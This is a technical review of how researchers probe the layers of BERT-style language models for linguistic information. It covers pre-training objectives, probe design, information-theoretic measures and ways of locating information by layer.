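# Which layers of pre-trained language models hold task-relevant information, and how pre-training changes this

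## BERT-style models and how they are pre-trained

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in October 2018. It takes in a passage and returns a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each word or piece of a word, rather than writing text. Other programs use those vectors to sort reviews, find names or rank search results. BERT computes the vectors in stages called layers, each of which revises the vectors from the layer below. Many researchers have tried to determine which layers hold the information needed for a given task, such as identifying a word's grammatical role or choosing the right form of a verb, and how the answer depends on how the model was first trained.

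BERT-style models (encoders) remain common because they need little computation to process large collections of documents, though far larger models now get most of the attention. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) introduced a redesign called ModernBERT in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* and remarked that many search and classification systems still used the original BERT. New models based on ModernBERT's design keep appearing. For example, *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) presents a family of Icelandic models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts.

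A single sentence is enough to show most of what is at issue. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, give this one, with a blank where the verb should be:

> The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies.

The model succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". To do so reliably, it must use the number (singular or plural) of "boy" rather than that of the nearer noun, "keys", which is plural and would take "go".

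### From text to hidden vectors

BERT cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It puts a classification token at the start of every input and uses a separator token to mark the boundary between passages. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a learned list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. The model adds two other lists to this embedding, one for the token's position and one for which of two passages it belongs to. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two model sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, and BERT-large has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token.

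A hidden vector is the list of numbers that represents one token at one layer. Layer 0 is the input embeddings, before the model adds any context. Layer 1 is the output of the first processing step, and the last layer is 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. The example sentence has ten tokens, excluding special tokens, so BERT-base produces 130 hidden vectors for it, thirteen per token. At layer 0, the vector at the blank is the same as at any other blank and contains no information about boys or keys.

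All the layers share one design, the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for machine translation. A layer carries out two steps. The first is self-attention. From each token's hidden vector the layer computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. In symbols, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a key:

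Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one, so each token receives a weighted average of values from the whole passage. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, with 12 per layer in BERT-base and 16 in BERT-large.

The second step is a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Attention is therefore the only step that moves information between tokens. If the vector at the blank comes to reflect the grammatical number of "boy", that information came through attention, either directly from "boy" or by way of other words.

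Each step adds its result to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it, which is called a residual connection. Vaswani and colleagues write the outcome as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where x is the incoming vector, Sublayer is one of the two steps, and LayerNorm rescales the sum to a standard range. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector as a channel that carries information between layers. This vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added, and an addition persists unless a later layer deletes it. Their description was meant for GPT-style models and ignores the rescaling. It is only approximate for BERT, which rescales after every addition. It fits ModernBERT better, because ModernBERT rescales the input to each step without rescaling the running sum.

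In any layer-wise result, finding information at a layer does not show that the layer computed it. The hidden vector at layer 6, for example, includes whatever layers 1 to 5 added that has not since been removed.

### The pre-training objectives

Before training, the weights are random and the vectors are of little use. Pre-training adjusts the weights using a prediction task, called the pre-training objective, on a large amount of raw text, which itself supplies the right answers. A small output step turns the last layer's vectors into predictions, and training adjusts the weights to make the right answers more probable. The objective therefore determines what the last layer must produce, but constrains the lower layers only through their effect on the last one.

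Devlin and colleagues pre-trained BERT on two tasks at once, using 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from Wikipedia. The main task is masked language modelling, in which BERT predicts a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens. Of these, 80% are replaced with the mask token, 10% are replaced with random tokens and 10% are left unchanged, because training only on masks would prepare the model poorly for ordinary text, where the mask token never occurs. BERT uses the last-layer vector at each chosen position to assign a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and is trained to make the original token as probable as possible. The other task is next-sentence prediction. BERT receives two passages and uses the last-layer vector of the classification token to predict whether the second followed the first in the source. In half the pairs it did, and in the other half the second passage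 was chosen at random.

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture but dropped next-sentence prediction. Devlin and colleagues had reported that dropping it hurt performance on several tasks. Liu and colleagues found results as good or slightly better without it, and suggested that the earlier test may have removed the task while still feeding the model paired passages. They also generated a new mask each time a passage was used, and trained for longer on more than 160GB of text, compared with BERT's 16GB. Without next-sentence prediction, RoBERTa's last layer is trained only to identify the tokens at the selected positions, and the vector at the front of the input has no target of its own.

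ModernBERT also uses masked language modelling alone, with 30% of tokens masked and 2 trillion tokens of training text. It has more layers (22 in the base model and 28 in the large one). Every third layer lets each token attend to the whole text, while the others restrict it to a window of 128 tokens. The window has no effect on a sentence as short as the example, but in a long document it limits how far information can travel in a single layer.

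GPT-style models predict from left to right. They block attention to later tokens, so that the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, and the last-layer vector must yield the *next* token. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, set out the two losses that training minimises, which in slightly simplified notation are:

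- masked: −Σ log p(xᵢ | the text with the masked tokens hidden), summed over the masked positions i
- left-to-right: −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t

In the example sentence, BERT builds its prediction in a separate vector at the blank. A GPT-style model must predict "goes" from its vector at the plural noun "keys", and it has no access to "to the movies", which comes later.

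*XLNet* (Yang, Dai et al., 2019) uses permutation language modelling to predict tokens one after another, as GPT does, while still using context from both sides. A sequence of T tokens can be predicted in T! possible orders. Training samples one of these orders, and the model predicts a token from those that precede it in that order. The words keep their true positions in the sentence, and only the order of prediction changes. In one order, the model has to predict "goes" with "movies" available and "keys" hidden, and in another, with "keys" available and "movies" hidden. To make learning easier, XLNet predicts only the tokens that come late in each order, because they have the most context.

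XLNet keeps two vectors at each position during pre-training, because a position's vector must include its own token when it helps to predict other tokens but exclude it when that token is the target. The content vector includes the token. The query vector includes only the position and the available context, and the model predicts the token from the last-layer query vector. Only the content vectors are kept after pre-training. Under the update rule that Yang and colleagues give, the last-layer query vectors use content vectors from one layer below, so the top layer of content vectors is never used for prediction during pre-training. This may be relevant when a study finds unusual results in XLNet's upper layers.

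*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced replaced-token detection, which trains two networks together. The generator, a small masked language model, fills masked positions with tokens sampled from its predictions. The discriminator receives the filled-in text and must label every token as original or replaced. A token counts as original if the generator happens to sample the original one. If the generator put "go" in the example sentence, the discriminator would have to flag it, and the singular "boy" would be a good clue. The discriminator's last-layer vector at each position has to yield only one probability, whereas BERT's has to yield one for each of 30,000 vocabulary entries. After training, Clark and colleagues discard the generator and keep the discriminator, which is the model people call ELECTRA. Its input never contains the mask token, so a fill-in-the-blank test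 does not carry over to it directly.

These models also differ in training data and other respects, so a difference between XLNet and BERT, for example, may not come from the pre-training objective. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues avoided this problem by training 38 models with matched architecture, size and data. Masked training generally did better than left-to-right training on tasks that depend on good text vectors, but not on all of them.

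### Frozen models, fine-tuned models and probes

There are two ways to use a pre-trained model for a task. Fine-tuning adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples of the task, which changes the model's weights and potentially its hidden vectors at every layer. The alternative is to freeze the model and feed its hidden vectors to a separate classifier, which requires choosing which layer to take them from.

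Devlin and colleagues showed early on that the choice of layer matters. They used BERT-base to find names of people, places and organisations in news text, and scored the results by F1, a measure on which 100 is perfect. The fine-tuned model reached 96.4. They also froze the model and trained a two-layer recurrent network on its outputs as a classifier. The input embeddings then gave 91.0, the last layer, which is the obvious default, gave 94.9, and the second-to-last layer gave 95.6. Joining the last four layers end to end gave 96.1. The 0.7-point difference between the last two layers is small, and the classifier was large enough to learn a fair amount of the task itself.

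A probe is also a classifier trained on a frozen model's vectors. Its purpose is to find out what the vectors contain, and researchers usually keep it small. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, used probes of this general kind to compare BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA layer by layer. For grammatical number, the probe that Lasri and colleagues used is about as simple as a classifier can be:

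p(singular) = σ(θ · h + b)

Here h is a hidden vector of 768 numbers, θ is a list of 768 learned weights, b is another learned number, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A researcher collects hidden vectors from one layer for many words whose grammatical number is known, fits θ and b, and checks the predictions on words held back from the fitting. Repeating this for every layer gives a layer profile, which plots the probe's score against layer number. Researchers disagree about how to score a probe, partly because a sufficiently powerful probe can learn the task by itself.

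### Three questions about one sentence

For "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies", a claim that some layer "has" the subject's number could be an answer to any of three questions:

1. Can a probe read the number from the hidden vectors at that layer?
2. Does the model use the number at that layer when it chooses between "goes" and "go"?
3. By what steps does the number get from "boy" to the blank?

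Lasri and colleagues studied all three questions in BERT-base, using sentences from Wikipedia, and found that the answers differ. A linear probe can read a noun's number from the noun's own vector at every layer, as expected, since "boy" is singular in any context. At the blank, the vector has no information about the noun's number at layer 0. The information builds up over the next layers, and by the middle layers the probe can recover nearly all of it.

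To test whether the model uses the number information that a linear probe can find, they removed it from the hidden vectors at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and checked whether the model still chose the right verb form. Removing it at the noun did harm only up to layer 8, while removing it at the blank did harm only after layer 9. In the top layers, a probe can therefore still read the number perfectly at the noun, but the model's choice of verb no longer depends on it there, which a layer profile for the noun would not show.

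To trace how information about the subject reaches the blank, they cut attention links. Stopping the blank from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by only about 10%, even across several layers. Stopping every token from attending to the subject lowered it by up to about 40%. Most of the information evidently travels through other words, but these cuts don't show which words or attention heads carry it.

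One practical reason to ask about layers is to choose which ones to build on. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) reports that on MTOP, a collection of requests to digital assistants, using a selected set of layers instead of the last one raised ModernBERT's accuracy from 78.07% to 94.48%. The selected layers were 1, 3, 4 and 15 out of 22. For BERT-large, the gain was much smaller, from 95.32% to 97.81%, and the selected layers were mostly late ones. Part of the improvement might come from four layers supplying more numbers than one, but the method also beat joining the final layers together.

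Researchers also edit hidden vectors to change what a model does, and the position of the edit matters as much as the layer. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) found that when several words in a sentence signal the subject's number, BERT's encoding of it is not tied to any one position at layer 8 but is tied to the verb's blank by layer 12. When the subject is the only signal, the encoding stays at the subject until layer 9. Editing the subject's vector alone at layer 8 could therefore work on one sentence and fail on another with the same subject and verb.

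## What it means for a layer to carry information

A claim that some layer "carries" a noun's grammatical number needs a measure of information. The standard one, mutual information, starts from entropy, the average number of bits it takes to state an uncertain value. If a label t occurs with probability p(t), its entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

If half the nouns in a collection are singular and half are plural, grammatical number has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely labels have an entropy of 2 bits. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the hidden vector R. The mutual information between label and vector is the difference:

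I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that probing should estimate the mutual information between T and R. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, because it depends on the true probability of each label given each vector, but a probe gives an upper bound. This bound is the probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigns to each right answer. Apart from sampling error, the cross-entropy cannot be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however large, although most of the field preferred simple ones.

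### Why the layers as a whole cannot gain information

Mutual information has a property that makes it awkward for comparing layers. The data-processing inequality states that for any function c,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

Computing something from R can lose information about T but cannot add any. BERT computes each layer's vectors from those of the layer below, with no other input from the sentence. If R₀, R₁, …, R₁₂ stand for the complete sets of vectors at each layer, then

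I(T; R₀) ≥ I(T; R₁) ≥ … ≥ I(T; R₁₂)

The losses may well be zero. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the vectors determine the sentence and every term in the chain is equal. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this for BERT, reasoning that two lists of real numbers are infinitely unlikely to match exactly. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models map different inputs to different representations. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from hidden activations. The proof has conditions, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets them. Recovering the text efficiently is a separate and harder problem.

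Total information would therefore be the same at every layer. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, so we could use a perfect probe to learn about the language but not about BERT.

But the inequality applies to all of a layer's vectors together, and most probes use only one or two. A single vector can still gain information about other words through attention. For example, the vector at the blank gains information about "boy".

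Mutual information would still give an uninformative profile for a single token. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that each individual vector, not just the full set of vectors for a sentence, is unique to its sentence and position. If that already holds at layer 1, the vector at the blank determines the whole sentence from layer 1 upward. Its mutual information with the subject's number would then jump from zero to its maximum at layer 1 and stay there. Linear probes show a gradual rise instead, so they must be measuring how easy the information is to read.

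### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with intercepted messages. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the enemy's plans as the decrypted one, since unlimited computation could turn one into the other, but only the decrypted message is of use to an ordinary reader. They therefore define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors. For a predictor f, let f[x](y) be the probability that it gives to label y after seeing x. Then

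H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where ∅ means that the predictor sees no input. The result, V-information, is the number of bits by which the input helps a predictor from this family. In probing, X is a hidden vector and V is a type of probe, such as all linear probes. Suppose singular and plural are equally common and the best linear probe leaves an average uncertainty of 0.2 bits per noun. The vectors then hold 0.8 bits of linearly usable information about number.

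If V contains every possible function, V-information is the same as mutual information. For a restricted family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information, as decryption does. A later layer can therefore have more usable information than an earlier one, so it is worth plotting V-information by layer. Xu and colleagues also showed that one can estimate V-information from a sample with a guaranteed margin of error, though the guarantee is weaker for more complex families.

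Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They pointed out that a function assigning each sentence a unique, arbitrary serial number would match BERT in mutual information, although nobody would call the serial numbers a good representation of grammar. They accept the data-processing argument but conclude from it that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information.

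### Linear and non-linear probes

The information measured at a layer depends on the family of probes. Suppose that each vector at layer 3 contains two numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and that a noun is plural exactly when a and b are equal. A linear probe adds up weighted entries, and no choice of weights on a and b separates plural from singular. Its best prediction is always 50%, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. A probe with a hidden layer can learn to compare a with b, and gets the full 1 bit. If layer 4 then adds the product ab to the vector as a new entry, the linear probe also gets 1 bit there. The linear profile therefore rises from 0 to 1 bit between the two layers, while the non-linear profile stays at 1 bit.

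Both profiles are correct. The linear one shows where number becomes linearly decodable, and the non-linear one shows that it was already recoverable in earlier layers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can have high mutual information with a property but little linearly usable information about it.

In practice, the gap between linear probes and probes with a hidden layer depends on the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a recurrent model slightly older than BERT. ELMo has a word-embedding layer and two contextual layers above it. For part of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on), a linear probe on layer 1 was right for 97.2% of words and a probe with one hidden layer for 97.3%. For finding the word that each word grammatically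 depends on, the simplest probe, which is linear in each of the two words' vectors, reached 89.0%, against 92.3% with a hidden layer.

There is no agreed rule for choosing the family of probes. Linear probes are easy to train and unlikely to solve the task by themselves, but they miss whatever the model stores in another form. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that the usual probe for syntactic trees depends on squared distances between vectors, so even a standard method isn't strictly linear. If the family is unrestricted, a good score may come from the probe's own power. It is still an open question which non-linear families have a principled justification.

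### When the probe learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang observed that if the vectors lose no information about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task from them. For example, a probe might identify the word "walk" from its vector and label it a verb because "walk" was usually a verb in the training labels. Its accuracy would then depend more on those labels than on any grammatical information in the vector.

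Their test for this is a control task. They gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "walk" might always be a preposition and "boy" always an adverb. No linguistic rule predicts such tags. A probe can only succeed by identifying the word and remembering its tag, and for words absent from the training data it must guess. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's layer 1 the results for part of speech were:

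| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is hardly better at grammar than the linear one but far better at memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer or training on fewer examples restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes, did not reliably help. Control tasks are still in use, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tagging in the same way.

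Selectivity is less convincing as a way of ranking layers, because a layer can score well partly by holding less information about word identity. Li and Subramani (2025, *Model Internal Sleuthing*) trained linear and non-linear probes at every layer of 25 models to predict several targets, including inflection (features such as plural or past tense). In BERT-base, a linear probe's accuracy on inflection peaked at 97.7% in the middle layers and fell to 95.1% at the top, but selectivity kept rising, from 35 points at the bottom to 61 at the top. Since selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, control accuracy must have dropped from about 59% to 34%. Selectivity therefore rose almost entirely because the control task's random tags became harder to learn, presumably because the identity of the word became harder to read.

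This conflicts with the idea that control accuracy measures the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the idea directly by running a control task on a model with random weights. Accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods, although the methods had not changed. Pimentel and colleagues also objected that control tasks allow each word only one tag, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. They thought it odd to penalise memorisation, because learning a language involves memorising many words.

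A control task exposes a probe that memorises labels word by word, but it would not reveal one that had learned a general rule of its own. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their larger probe often tagged names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. They suspected that the probe was combining separate signs of being plural and of being a name, which the model itself may never do.

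### Counting the bits

Accuracy doesn't measure how much work a probe needed to reach its score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating probing as a problem of sending data. Alice and Bob both have the hidden vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. Without a model, sending N labels with K possible values takes N log₂ K bits. If she uses a probe that predicts the labels from the vectors, a label given probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so good predictions shorten the message. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

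Online coding includes that cost without sending any weights. Alice sends a first block of labels at full price. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the first block has t₁ items, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ), summed over all later items i

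where p comes from the probe trained on the blocks before item i. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples makes most of the data cheap, and one that needs many examples does not. To compare tasks of different sizes, researchers divide the cost without a model by the cost with the probe:

compression = N log₂ K / L

A value of 1 means the vectors were no help. Fayyaz and colleagues chose this measure to compare models, partly because it scores each layer on its own.

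Take 1,000 items with four equally likely labels. Without a model they cost 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 bits. If a probe brings the total to 500 bits, compression is 4. The invented figures below show how two layers, A and B, could differ:

| Items sent | Layer A, bits per item | Layer A, total | Layer B, bits per item | Layer B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.00 | 200 | 2.00 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 0.90 | 90 | 1.90 | 190 |
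| 201–400 | 0.45 | 90 | 1.25 | 250 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.20 | 120 | 0.60 | 360 |
| All | | 500 | | 1,000 |

Suppose that the probes on layers A and B both label 95% of new items correctly after training on all 1,000 items. The layers are equal in accuracy, but layer A has a compression score of 4 and layer B has a score of 2, because the probe on layer A learned the pattern after a hundred examples, while the probe on layer B needed several hundred.

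In real models, code length can distinguish layers with nearly equal probe accuracy. Voita and Titov found part-of-speech accuracies of 97.5% at ELMo's layer 1 and 97.3% at layer 2, with online code lengths of 96 and 115 kilobits. Rerunning the probes from a different random start reversed the order of the accuracies, but the code lengths stayed well apart. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on random control tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Across ten probe settings, code length always led to the right conclusion about these two tasks, while accuracy led to the wrong one in eight.

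Voita and Titov also tried variational coding, which includes the probe's weights in the code length and prunes unneeded units. A probe that began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units shrank to 55 and 35 units for parts of speech at ELMo's layer 1, and to 272 and 260 for the random tags. They report that the variational and online codes agree, but this holds for the broad pattern and not for every comparison between layers. For named entities, the variational code is shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2 (27 kilobits against 30), while the online code is slightly shorter at layer 2 (26 against 27). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which still uses this kind of probing, cites earlier work in which online coding gave much tighter bounds.

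Measuring description length removes most of the need to tune the probe and penalises memorisation, but the sender and receiver must still agree on which family of probes to train. The score also depends on the amount of data, since a larger dataset spreads the bits needed to learn the task over more examples. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) builds this dependence into its definition of mutual information, which measures what an observer with limited data can extract. Like V-information, this quantity does not obey the data-processing inequality.

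### Subtracting what the word already tells

Neither selectivity nor description length separates what a layer has worked out from context from what the word alone would tell. The obvious remedy is to subtract the score of a baseline, such as the layer-0 vector:

baselined score = Perf(layer) − Perf(baseline)

Hewitt and colleagues showed how baselined scores can mislead. A layer might record a word's part of speech only when it is unusual for that word, as when "love" is a verb in a text where it is mostly a noun. Such cases are rare, so a probe on this layer would do worse than one on the plain word embedding, and the baselined score would be negative even though the layer contains the part-of-speech information that requires context.

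Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes. One receives the baseline vector joined to the layer's vector, and the other receives the baseline joined to a string of zeros:

conditional score = Perf([baseline; layer]) − Perf([baseline; 0])

If Perf is negative cross-entropy, the score estimates the V-information that the layer adds to the baseline, I_V(layer → Y | baseline). The layer is not penalized for lacking information that the baseline already provides.

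RoBERTa's part-of-speech information declined in the later layers when measured with the baselined score. The conditional score showed that only the information already available at layer 0 declined, while the rest persisted much deeper. Conditioning also narrowed the differences between layers for dependency labels (such as subject or object), but it did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

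ELMo's two contextual layers show how much depends on the measure. The figures are all for part of speech, though the last two rows come from a different collection of text, and the compression figures from a larger probe:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Compression, online code | 53.1 | 44.3 |
| Baselined score, in bits | 0.20 | 0.16 |
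| Conditional score, in bits | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Layer 2 ranks first only on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang had suggested that layer 1's advantage in accuracy might come from easier access to word identity. The conditional scores partly support this, since the gap halves when both probes are given word identity.

Conditional probing does not determine which family of probes to use. It also does not measure how many examples a probe needs, though one could combine it with description length. Nor can it show whether a layer still holds the information in the baseline, because the probe always receives the baseline as input.

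### Hard cases

An untrained network is a severe test of probing because it has learned nothing about language. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. A probe for part of speech reached 91.3% accuracy on the embeddings, 95.7% on the random network's first layer and 97.8% on the trained network's first layer. Compression was 24.5, 38.5 and 58.8 respectively. The random layer mixes in vectors from neighbouring words, and a probe can learn to use the mixture. Hewitt and Liang found that a non-linear probe scored almost the same on an untrained network as on ELMo's second layer, at 97.1% against 97.0%.

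If carrying information means that a probe can extract it, the untrained layer carries information about part of speech, so a high probe score is not evidence of learning. Comparison with an untrained network isolates the effect of pre-training, and the size of that effect varies by task. For labelling phrases (as noun phrases, verb phrases and so on), the untrained layer barely improved on the embeddings, with compression of 8.2 against 7.7, while the trained layer reached 15.6.

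Together, the layer-0 vectors hold at least as much information about the sentence as any later layer, by the data-processing inequality, but a single layer-0 vector holds only the word and its position. Any statement about what layer 0 carries is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which vectors the probe sees, as well as the family of probes.

A word alone reveals much about its part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of part of speech in English text at 3.61 bits. Knowing only the word reduced this to 0.64 bits, and knowing its multilingual BERT vector reduced it to 0.23. For dependency labels, which depend more on context, the entropy was 4.48 bits, falling to 1.35 given the word and 0.45 given the BERT vector. But in six of their eleven languages, fastText word vectors, which ignore context, did as well as BERT or better on part of speech. The true mutual information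 cannot be higher for fastText than for BERT if, as they assumed, BERT's vectors determine the words. They attributed the result to the difficulty of fitting probes with limited data, so even estimates from the best available probes partly measure how easily a probe can extract the information.

Some properties, such as the grammatical number of "boy", follow from the word alone, so a probe can predict them at any layer where it can still identify the word. For such a property, conditional probing against layer 0 would give a score near zero at every layer, even if the model represented number clearly and separately. A better check is to test the probe on nouns absent from its training data. Success there rules out simple recall, though the embeddings may already mark plurals in a regular way.

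Li and Subramani's results on lexemes show how hard such a profile is to interpret. A lexeme is a word's dictionary entry, so "walk" and "walked" share one. In BERT-base, a linear probe's accuracy on lexemes fell from 85.8% at the bottom of the model to 50.7% at the top. This could reflect a steady loss of word identity, but selectivity was only 9 to 13 points throughout, meaning the probe learned random tags nearly as well as real lexemes. Non-linear probes were slightly more accurate at most depths but less selective, which Li and Subramani took as a sign that some of the extra accuracy was memorisation. They also cautioned that lexemes far outnumber inflections and that many of the errors fall on rare words, so part of the contrast between the lexeme and inflection profiles may arise because lexemes are harder to predict.

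## Which layer holds what, and whether BERT's layers follow a fixed order

A layer profile for BERT-base contains thirteen scores, one for each layer from 0 to 12. To compare tasks or models, researchers usually reduce the profile to a single location, such as "layer 7". They do this in several ways, which can give very different answers for the same task.

The choice matters for one of the best-known claims about BERT, that its layers repeat the stages of the classical natural language processing (NLP) pipeline in the same order. In this older kind of language software, a chain of separate programs processed each sentence. One program labelled parts of speech, the next worked out the grammatical structure, and later ones dealt with meaning, such as who did what to whom.

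### Measures of location

The simplest way to locate information is to pick the layer whose probe scores highest. This suits someone choosing a layer to build on, but it ignores how the other layers score. When several layers score almost the same, a difference of a tenth of a point can move the result to a distant layer.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, gave one probe access to all the layers at once. It receives a weighted sum of each token's hidden vectors:

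h = γ Σ s(ℓ) h(ℓ), summed over layers ℓ = 0, …, L

Here h(ℓ) is the token's vector at layer ℓ, L is the last layer and γ is a learned scaling factor. The mixing weights s(ℓ) are positive and sum to one. Training sets them along with the rest of the probe, so the layers that help most should get the largest weights. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ s(ℓ)

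Mixing weights do not show how many layers a probe needs before it can get an example right. For that, Tenney and colleagues used cumulative scoring. They trained a series of probes in which P(ℓ) can use layer ℓ and every layer below it, and measured how much each new layer adds:

Δ(ℓ) = Score(P(ℓ)) − Score(P(ℓ−1))

expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed over ℓ = 1, …, L

The expected layer is roughly the average layer at which an example becomes solvable. The average excludes examples the probe already gets right at layer 0 and examples it never gets right.

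Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, compared each layer with the one directly below it. They measured the gain in accuracy in two ways:

local gain = Acc(ℓ) − Acc(ℓ−1)

conditional local gain = Acc([ℓ; ℓ−1]) − Acc(ℓ−1)

The second is conditional probing with the layer below, instead of layer 0, as the baseline. To compare tasks, Kunz and Kuhlmann set negative gains to zero and divide each positive gain by the sum of the positive gains. They argue that the part-of-speech tagger's position in a hand-built pipeline is the step that adds the tags, no matter how long later steps keep using them.

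The invented profile below, for a model with six layers, shows how far apart these measures can be.

| Layer | Probe on this layer alone | Gain over the layer below | Probe on all layers so far | Mixing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | | 70 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 82 | +12 | 82 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 86 | +4 | 87 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 88 | +2 | 90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 89 | +1 | 91 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 87 | −2 | 92 | 0.20 |
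| 6 | 80 | −7 | 92 | 0.10 |

The best-scoring layer is 4 and the centre of gravity is about 3.4. The expected layer is only 1.8, because 12 of the 22 points that context adds come at layer 1. Layer 1 also has the largest gain, with 63% of all positive gains. Layer 4 is the best source of vectors for an application, but it would be wrong to say that the model computes the answer there.

Averages also cannot show whether information is concentrated in the middle layers or spread evenly across all of them. In BERT-large, equal weights on layers 0 to 24 and a weight of 1 on layer 12 alone both give a centre of gravity of 12. Tenney and colleagues therefore also report how far each set of weights or gains is from uniform.

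The same problem affects averages based on other scores. Fayyaz and colleagues compute the centre of gravity from each layer's compression instead of from mixing weights. For dependency labels in BERT-base, compression peaks at layer 8 with a score of 15.25. But even the worst layer scores 5.99, and the centre of gravity is only 6.5, compared with 6 for a flat profile. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) subtracts the lowest score from every layer's score before averaging. Doing that here moves the centre to 7.0.

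### Vector length and mixing weights

Mixing weights are comparable across layers only if the layers' vectors have similar lengths (norms). A layer's contribution to the sum is its weight times its vector, so a layer with short vectors needs a larger weight to contribute as much as one with long vectors.

Suppose layers 0 and 6 are equally useful to the probe, but their vectors have lengths 1 and 20. The layers need weights of about 0.95 and 0.05 to contribute equally, which puts the centre of gravity at 0.3. If the researcher first divides every vector by its length, equal contributions require equal weights, and the centre of gravity is 3.

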